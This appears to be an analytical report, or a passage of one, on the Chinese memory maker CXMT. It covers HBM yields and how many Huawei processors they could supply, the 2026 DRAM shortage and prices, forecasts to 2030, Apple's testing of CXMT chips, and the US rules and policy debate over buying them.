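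The two accounts are consistent if the August batches were for testing and the later production is for sale. Either way, CXMT is at least a generation behind Samsung, which in July was already selling HBM4 and sending customers samples of its successor.

Limited production is hard to reconcile with the 30,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for the end of the year. Even at its low yields, CXMT would make about 500,000 stacks a month from that many wafers. CXMT may have enough machines for 30,000 wafers a month but not be running them all, or it may be behind the forecast.

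Downing reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM and has not named the manufacturer. Wang and colleagues expected Huawei and CXMT to develop custom HBM that doesn't follow the industry standard, so CXMT could be the manufacturer. If it is, CXMT's HBM output in 2026 is larger than the Reuters account suggests.

### How many processors 30,000 wafers a month could equip

The answer depends on the size of CXMT's HBM chip, for which there seems to be no public measurement. The chip must be larger than the company's 67-square-millimetre PC chip if it holds the same 16 gigabits. A standard HBM stack covers roughly 110 to 120 square millimetres, and the chips inside can't be larger than that. A wafer holds about 580 chips of 110 square millimetres each.

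At SemiAnalysis's yields for 8-high HBM3, the calculation for a full year is:

- 30,000 wafers × 12 months × 580 chips = 209 million chips
- 209 million × 35 percent = 73 million working chips
- 73 million ÷ 8 = 9.1 million stacks assembled
- 9.1 million × 70 percent = 6.4 million working stacks

At eight stacks each, this is enough for 800,000 processors like the 910C. Some would fail when Huawei attaches the memory, so at the 80 percent success rate that Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, Huawei would end up with 640,000.

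The next table shows how the result changes with the overall yield, which is the chip yield multiplied by the stacking yield. It leaves out losses from attaching the memory.

| Overall yield | Stacks a year | Processors with eight stacks | Processors with four stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.9 million | 490,000 | 980,000 |
| 20% | 5.2 million | 650,000 | 1.3 million |
| 25% (35% × 70%) | 6.4 million | 800,000 | 1.6 million |
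| 50% | 13 million | 1.6 million | 3.3 million |
| 70% | 18 million | 2.3 million | 4.6 million |

It is unclear which row of the table the Reuters figure of 20 to 30 percent belongs in, because it could be the yield of finished stacks or of the chips alone. If it is the share of finished stacks that work, it agrees with SemiAnalysis's estimate. If it covers only the chips, and 70 percent of stacks then survive assembly, the overall yield is 14 to 21 percent. Chip size matters less, since a chip of 120 square millimetres would reduce every figure in the table by about 9 percent.

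The last column also needs a caveat, because each of the four stacks in the smaller version of the 950DT has to hold 24 gigabytes, and a stack of eight 16-gigabit chips holds only 16. CXMT would have to make 24-gigabit HBM chips or stack twelve 16-gigabit chips. With 12-high stacks and the same fault rate per layer, 30,000 wafers a month would make about 3.6 million stacks a year, enough for 890,000 processors.

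CXMT will have made much less than this in 2026, because it reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year and Epoch AI allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a processor. If HBM production rose steadily from 5,000 wafers a month, about 110,000 wafers could have gone into processors finished in 2026. Those wafers would make 1.1 million 12-high stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and that XMC supplies a further tenth as much. Huawei would then have enough HBM for about 230,000 processors, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000.

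Both results start from SemiAnalysis's wafer figures, so they are not independent. If CXMT began selling HBM only in November or December, both results are too high.

### What more HBM would do for Huawei

Raising the yield is the cheapest way for CXMT to make more HBM, because going from 25 to 50 percent would double the number of stacks without taking any wafers from commodity DRAM. Using more wafers for HBM would also increase output.

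Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay far behind Nvidia, the American company that leads in AI processors. Epoch AI measures output by total computing power, expressed in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 processor. On that measure, Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026, including processors with foreign HBM or no HBM. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028.

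HBM supply explains most of Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power in 2026, but a smaller share of it in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times because its processors improve faster. The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth, where Huawei's output using Chinese-made HBM would reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

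Epoch AI's deliberately generous case for 2030 assumes that China can start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above even Citrini's 1.41 million, and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 percent as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia does in 2028. These comparisons leave out software and networking. Huawei connects far more processors into one system than Nvidia does, which could partly make up for its weaker processors.

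### Profit favours commodity DRAM

In a shortage, each wafer CXMT moves to HBM costs it a lot of money. An ordinary G4 wafer holds about 12,400 gigabits after yield losses, which sell for about $21,800 at the third-quarter price estimated earlier, $1.76 a gigabit. At SemiAnalysis's yields, an HBM wafer holds only about 2,270 gigabits (280 gigabytes). CXMT therefore gives up more than five gigabits of ordinary DRAM for each gigabit of HBM it makes, compared with the usual three.

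At $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI uses as a very conservative price for HBM, the wafer would bring in about $4,300. CXMT would have to charge around $77 a gigabyte to earn as much as it does from commodity DRAM. With a 70 percent yield, it would need to charge only $27 a gigabyte.

At these prices, using 30,000 wafers a month for HBM would cost CXMT about $6.3 billion a year in lost revenue, or 9 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The true cost could be much lower. Reuters reports that CXMT's HBM3E will probably cost more than foreign equivalents, and Chinese buyers who already pay several times the normal price may accept that. However, stacking and the equipment for it would add to CXMT's costs.

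The calculation would also change if the shortage ended. If commodity DRAM prices fell by three-quarters, an ordinary wafer would bring in about $5,500, not much more than an HBM wafer at $15 a gigabyte.

### State policy favours HBM

Beijing wants Chinese companies to have a domestic alternative to Nvidia, but China can't produce competing chips in quantity without HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls during trade talks in 2025, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Li reported that CXMT carries "heavy policy expectations" to provide a domestic supply of HBM.

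Wang and colleagues think CXMT is right to favour commodity DRAM for now, for reasons of profit and technical readiness. But they also treat the company as a strategic asset that the state can direct, and their forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers in 2028 assumes government pressure. If that pressure is weaker than they expect, or CXMT resists it, the number will be lower.

Counterpoint Research appears to expect less. It says CXMT's HBM revenue could reach $2 billion by 2028, mainly from Huawei, if CXMT can make 12-high HBM3 in volume. At $15 a gigabyte and SemiAnalysis's 8-high yields, CXMT would need about 40,000 wafers a month to bring in that much. With better yields or higher prices, it would need even fewer.

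High DRAM prices make HBM less attractive to CXMT, but they also make it easier for the company to afford. Wang (2026) reports in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that the company's profits are giving it more resources to expand in HBM. CXMT can now absorb a loss on 30,000 wafers a month, which would have been very hard in 2024.

### Whether the listing pays for HBM

Counterpoint lists HBM3 among the uses of the money from CXMT's listing, but Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus. Their account is better evidence of what CXMT formally promised investors, because it describes each project and gives the amount allotted to it, while Counterpoint doesn't say which project would pay for HBM3. Some of the money could still go to HBM3. HBM is made by stacking DRAM chips, so a better DRAM process would help with HBM too, and the research budget is broad enough to include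 work on stacking.

CXMT may have had a reason to leave HBM out of its prospectus. Washington has singled out HBM for controls, and Patel and colleagues were already calling for CXMT to go on the Entity List because of HBM. Advertising an HBM project would have strengthened their case.

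## The memory shortage, prices and the buyers of CXMT's chips

Commodity DRAM is scarce, mainly because of AI, so it earns CXMT more than HBM does. The Big Three have given more of their wafers to HBM, which yields fewer bits per wafer, and data centres are buying more ordinary DRAM for their servers. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* warns of shortages and higher prices for phones, laptops, games consoles, tractors and hospital equipment.

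### Why AI servers need so much ordinary DRAM

An AI server needs memory for each conversation as well as for the model. As a chatbot reads and writes, the server stores intermediate results for every token so that the processor doesn't have to calculate them again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026) gives its size as:

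bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × conversations × bytes per number

The layers are the stages that each token passes through, and the heads are the parts of a layer that compare tokens with one another. Each head stores two lists of numbers per token, and the head dimension is the length of each list. A model with 80 layers, 8 heads and a head dimension of 128 needs about 330,000 bytes of memory per token if each number takes 2 bytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then needs about 33 gigabytes, and a server handles many conversations at once.

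When the cache no longer fits in HBM, the server can delete part of it and recalculate it later, or move part of it to ordinary DRAM or flash. In March 2025, Nvidia released software for moving it. Models also write much longer answers than they did in late 2024. The average length has grown more than fivefold a year since then, to between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens per question, according to Nvidia data that TrendForce cites.

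AI agents, which plan tasks and run other software, also add to demand for ordinary DRAM, because much of their work runs on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in a server. TrendForce expects the ratio of CPU work to AI-processor work to rise to about 1:1, from between 1:8 and 1:4. Nvidia designed its newest CPU, Vera, to use up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, as much memory as 125 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Even Nvidia can't get all the memory it wants. It has halved the capacity of the memory modules in its next system because suppliers' early plans for 2027 included too little for it.

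The Big Three could move wafers back to ordinary DRAM fairly easily. According to ChinaTalk, the fab equipment is the same and only the masks have to change, but the expensive machines for stacking HBM would then sit idle. Memory makers also expect AI demand to be steadier than demand for PCs and phones. Samsung is therefore building its next fabs mainly for HBM, although some ordinary DRAM now has better margins than HBM3E.

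### Prices in 2026

DRAM revenue reached about $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369 percent from a year earlier. Bit shipments grew by about 4 percent that quarter. If they had grown at that rate in each of the past four quarters, they would be up 17 percent over the year, and the average price per bit would be about four times as high as a year before. Counterpoint's Choi Jeong-gu told 박 that price rather than volume was still driving the boom, and that buyers cared more about securing supply than negotiating the price.

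At the quarter's average price of $1.90 a gigabit, the 16 gigabytes of DRAM in a typical laptop cost about $243, up from roughly $60. At September's contract price of $48 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the same amount of memory would have cost a PC maker $384. Apple raised the prices of MacBooks and iPads in June and blamed "unsustainable" memory prices, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026).

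### How long the shortage could last

Most forecasters expect the shortage to last at least until late 2027. Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated in June that DRAM supply would fall short by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by 10 to 15 percent in 2027, and thought the shortage could last through 2028. The Swiss bank UBS expected the boom to continue until at least late 2027, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT wins $3 billion memory supply deal with Tencent, sources say* (2026).

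In September, Counterpoint Research forecast that DRAM capacity would grow by 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, with the expansion coming more than six months earlier than the firm had previously expected (Hwang, 2026, *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*). The firm attributed part of the increase to China.

SemiAnalysis expects the combined capacity of the four largest makers to grow 46 percent, from 1.86 million wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 2.72 million at the end of 2028, and it still expects a shortage with that much new capacity. Counterpoint's forecast of 50 percent growth is close to this if it also counts from the end of 2025. If it counts from the end of 2026, its forecast is much higher than SemiAnalysis's, which is only 32 percent from that date.

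Hwang also thinks a gradual fall in prices is unlikely for at least 18 months, or until about March 2028, because long-term agreements have become more common. Reuters reports that these agreements often include advance payments and a price band, and that some large cloud companies have committed more than half of their volumes for three to five years. If a contract sets a minimum of $1.50 a gigabit and the market price drops to $1.00, the buyer still pays $1.50, so the average price falls more slowly than the market price.

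Real demand could be lower than orders. Hwang warns that server makers could start double ordering, as phone makers did in 2026. A buyer who needs 100 chips might order 100 from each of two suppliers, then cancel one order once chips are easier to get. Total orders would be twice what buyers need, then collapse when they cancel. Double ordering is more expensive for buyers who have paid in advance, but not all have.

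### Citrini's supply and demand for 2030

Citrini also forecast a DRAM shortage in 2030. The table gives its figures, as reported by Tom's Hardware, in exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

| | Demand | Supply | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Commodity DRAM for AI agents' CPUs | 75 | | |
| Commodity DRAM for other cloud servers | 25 | | |
| Commodity DRAM for PCs, phones and similar devices | 20 | | |
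| All commodity DRAM | 120 | 91.3 | 28.7 |
| Total | 157.5 | 128.8 | 28.7 |

Tom's Hardware puts the shortfall at "roughly 25%", which is about right as a share of commodity DRAM demand (24 percent) but too high as a share of all DRAM demand (18 percent).

At the third quarter's average price, $200 billion bought about 13 exabytes, or 53 at an annual rate. Citrini therefore expects supply to grow nearly two and a half times by 2030 and demand to triple. Its supply forecast assumes a very large expansion, to 4.8 million wafers a month across the industry at the end of 2030. SemiAnalysis forecasts 2.72 million for the four largest makers at the end of 2028.

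China accounts for much of that expansion. If CXMT reached only the roughly 600,000 wafers a month that three sources described to Reuters, instead of Citrini's 950,000, the world would produce about 10 exabytes less DRAM a year, and the shortfall would grow to 39 exabytes, about a third of commodity demand. This assumes that all the missing wafers would have made commodity DRAM on G5 with an 85 percent yield.

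The demand figure is even less certain, because AI agents account for 75 of the 120 exabytes of commodity demand. If agents needed 38 percent less memory than Citrini expects, there would be no shortfall. Software that compresses the KV cache or shares memory between agents could reduce demand by that much, and so could slower adoption.

The shortfall also depends on how memory makers divide their wafers between HBM and commodity DRAM. 37.5 exabytes of HBM, at three times the wafer area per gigabyte, use as much silicon as 112 exabytes of commodity DRAM, which is more than the commodity supply in the table. Makers could cover the commodity shortfall by producing about a quarter less HBM. They would do that only if commodity DRAM earned them more, so a shortage on this scale would probably be shared between the two markets.

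### Whether Chinese memory will flood the market

Chinese companies have flooded other industries with cheap products. Seven US senators wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, on 29 July that Beijing's subsidies for steel, batteries and shipbuilding had pushed prices below market levels and driven Western producers out, according to the Office of Senator Schumer (2026). CXMT's accounts give some support to the fear that the same could happen in memory chips. The company kept expanding even though its gross margin in 2023 was minus 113 percent, so its chips cost more than twice as much to make as they sold for.

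CXMT did not need to undercut its competitors in 2026. Its average price in the first quarter was only 5 to 10 percent below the Big Three's. According to the senators, CXMT sometimes charges more than its competitors and has raised prices for existing customers. Wang and colleagues think fears of a flood of Chinese chips are overblown for at least the next two years.

CXMT is also too small to end the shortage alone. SemiAnalysis expects it to provide 27 percent of the wafer capacity that the four largest makers add from 2026 to 2028, but each of its wafers holds less memory, so its share of the added bits would be closer to a sixth. If CXMT doubled its planned 2027 expansion by adding another 70,000 wafers a month, the extra wafers would yield about 10 billion gigabits in a full year, or roughly 2 percent of current world shipments. The expected shortage is 10 to 15 percent.

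Citrini expects China's own demand to absorb most of the new Chinese output, and SemiAnalysis expects the same of CXMT's output. Buyers elsewhere can still get some relief, because if Lenovo or Alibaba buys a chip from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung can sell its chip to someone else. But if the Chinese buyer would otherwise have gone without, the purchase doesn't free up a chip for anyone else. In a shortage some buyers always go without, so a larger Chinese supply lowers world prices by less than the number of new chips suggests.

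The risk of a flood is greater after 2028. Many of the Big Three's new fabs should be running by then, and DRAM could return to its usual cycle of shortage and glut, according to ChinaTalk. CXMT's production cost was about 18 cents a gigabit in the third quarter, about a tenth of its estimated selling price, so it could cut prices steeply before losing money on each chip. Its state shareholders have already supported it through years of losses. The history that the senators describe would be much more relevant in a slump than it was in 2026.

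### CXMT's customers

Chinese companies buy most of CXMT's chips. Its prospectus lists the large cloud providers Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, TikTok owner ByteDance, PC maker Lenovo, and Xiaomi among its major customers, according to Reuters.

In June 2026 Reuters reported that Tencent had agreed to buy more than 20 billion yuan ($2.94 billion) of server DRAM from CXMT. Two sources said the agreement lasted up to three years, and a third said up to five. The sources did not make clear whether it included HBM. CXMT was discussing similar agreements with other large Chinese internet companies. At the briefing Zhang covered, chief executive Cao Kanyu said CXMT had signed such agreements with several major customers by November.

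The Tencent agreement is a strong endorsement of CXMT's server memory, but it doesn't reserve much of the company's output. At the third-quarter price estimated earlier, $2.94 billion buys about 1.7 billion gigabits, roughly two weeks of CXMT's production. Even if Tencent pays a quarter of that price, the agreement covers about two months' production, spread over three to five years.

Phone makers may have reserved more. MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026) cites a trade-press report that Huawei and Xiaomi have reserved most of CXMT's output through long-term contracts at high prices. Reuters does not name Huawei among CXMT's customers, and the cloud companies and Lenovo also need large amounts, so "most" may refer only to phone memory. In any case, CXMT's fabs are full. Li reported in September that the company expected supply to stay tight for the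 rest of the year and was expanding further into server memory.

CXMT's foreign sales are still mainly an ambition. In August, Semafor's *Chinese chip giant plays down US curbs* (2026) reported that CXMT wanted to expand overseas and had told investors that American restrictions had little effect. Han's *Apple is only the test* (2026) describes North American cloud companies as the larger target for CXMT and YMTC. ChinaTalk suggests that leading PC makers want to approve CXMT as a supplier mainly to bargain with the Big Three. They can do that without buying many of its chips. Some CXMT memory may also reach other countries inside the PCs that Lenovo sells worldwide.

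### Apple has tested CXMT's chips but announced no purchase

Apple is the best-known potential foreign customer. It tested CXMT memory in several product lines, including iPhones and MacBooks, in the summer of 2026, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026). China Economic Review's *Apple testing CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks* (2026) reported on 12 August that the two companies had held early talks about supplying memory for some devices sold in China. At the end of July, Apple had not announced any agreement to buy from CXMT or YMTC, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

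A phone maker tests a new memory chip for speed, heat, power use and reliability before approving it for production, and then has to agree on a price and quantity. According to the August reports, Apple was somewhere between the tests and that agreement. The reports are not evidence that iPhones contain CXMT memory.

Apple planned to use Chinese chips in devices for the Chinese market, which would free chips from its other suppliers for the United States, according to MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Buy Memory Chips From Chinese Makers* (2026). CXMT's domestic sales could help buyers elsewhere in the same way, by freeing other suppliers' chips.

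Apple's attempt to get a lower price seems to have failed. MacRumors reports that CXMT refused to cut its quote for LPDDR5X and kept it at or above Samsung's and SK hynix's prices, which left Apple with less bargaining power. MacRumors partly attributes the refusal to CXMT's higher production costs, but this is unconvincing because those costs are only about a tenth of revenue. CXMT could have afforded a discount but had no reason to give one, since its fabs were full and other customers were waiting.

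Yang (2026), in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*, pointed out that even if Washington agreed, Apple might not get the memory because CXMT had no spare capacity.

### What American rules allow

American companies can legally buy standard memory chips from CXMT. Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*, explains that they need a licence to share product information with CXMT or YMTC, and a chipmaker would need that information to design a custom part. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said that for memory "there isn't a lot of customization".

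Apple asked Washington for an assurance that it would not later put CXMT on the Entity List, a step that would effectively cut off the supply, according to MacRumors' *Apple Begins Testing Controversial Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the *Wall Street Journal* on 14 August that the administration was "not in favor" of Apple using Chinese memory. His statement has no legal force, but his department maintains the Entity List. Less than two weeks later, Han cited sources who thought Washington could still allow the purchases after President Trump's planned meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September.

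| Rule | Status | Effect on buying CXMT's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | YMTC is on it; CXMT was not in August 2026 | None for CXMT |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (Section 1260H) | Pentagon named CXMT again on 8 June 2026 | Restricts defence purchases, not ordinary commercial ones |
| Defence procurement ban (Section 805) | In force since 30 June 2026 | Affects defence contractors and their suppliers |
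| Federal purchasing ban (Section 5949) | Starts on 23 December 2027 | Will stop agencies from buying products that contain the chips |

TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) counts 188 companies on the updated Pentagon list. MacTrast's *Chinese RAM supplier CXMT Takes Pentagon to Court Over Supplier Blacklist* reports that CXMT has sued the Pentagon for including it.

Congress passed the federal purchasing ban in its defence bill for 2023, and regulators proposed detailed rules for it in February 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The ban also covers chips from YMTC and SMIC, Clifford (2026) reported in *SMIC, ChangXin Memory Chips Face Ban in Proposed US Agency Rule*. The ban gives Apple a commercial reason to keep CXMT's memory out of devices sold in the United States, because federal agencies could not buy a model that contained it.

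### The American debate over buying from CXMT

Supporters of allowing the purchases hope for cheaper phones and PCs. ChinaTalk estimates that access to CXMT could reduce coming memory price increases by 5 to 15 percent, mainly by giving buyers an alternative when they negotiate. If this range is a proportion of the increase, a 20 percent rise would shrink to between 17 and 19 percent. ChinaTalk calls the estimate rough. CXMT's reported refusal to give Apple a discount suggests that even the lower figure may be too optimistic during the shortage.

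ChinaTalk also mentions a "naive" calculation in which access to CXMT raises the world's supply of commodity DRAM by over 25 percent. That is much too high for 2026, since CXMT sold only about a tenth of the world's DRAM bits in the third quarter. Those chips are also already in use, so American buyers could outbid Chinese ones for them without increasing the world's supply.

Critics worry mainly about security and dependence. Sobolik, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that compromised chips could give China lasting access to American systems or leak data, and that Beijing could cut off supply in a crisis. A cut-off is the more concrete danger for consumer devices. It would do little damage if CXMT supplied chips only for phones sold in China, but much more if Apple relied on them worldwide.

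The senators don't believe Apple would use CXMT's chips only in devices sold in China. They wrote that once Apple has approved a part, using it everywhere is "a single procurement decision away". They also argued that Apple's approval would encourage other companies to buy the chips. The federal purchasing ban makes worldwide use less likely, though Apple could still put them in devices for Europe or India.

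Some of the opponents have commercial interests. Micron urged the administration to reject Apple's plan, according to iClarified's *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). It would lose pricing power if large customers had another supplier. The senators' letter mentions new memory factories in Indiana, Idaho, New York and Virginia, and five of its seven signers represent one of the first three states or a neighboring state. Micron's estimate of the danger is not neutral, though that doesn't make the security argument wrong.

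The two sides also disagree about whether the purchases would help China's AI industry. ChinaTalk argues that good profits from ordinary DRAM could lead CXMT to give fewer wafers to HBM. Critics reply that the money would pay for HBM research. Neither effect is likely to be large during the shortage, because Apple's orders would mostly replace those of Chinese customers who already pay similar prices, and CXMT has more cash than it can quickly spend. Apple's technical help may matter more. Its engineers would work with CXMT to make its chips more reliable and better at handling heat, and some of that knowledge could apply to HBM.

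ChinaTalk concludes that the United States should allow Chinese memory in products for the Chinese market. It plays down the danger of dependence because it expects export controls to keep CXMT several generations behind. That argument weakened in September 2026, when CXMT began mass-producing G5, a process closer to the Big Three's than the ones ChinaTalk had in mind.

ChinaTalk also suggests that Washington could allow purchases now and stop them later. Purchases would be harder to stop once they had begun, because a company that has spent months approving a supplier has good reason to keep it. Apple gave up a plan to buy flash memory from YMTC in 2022 after objections in Congress, but Chinese memory had not yet become part of its supply chain.
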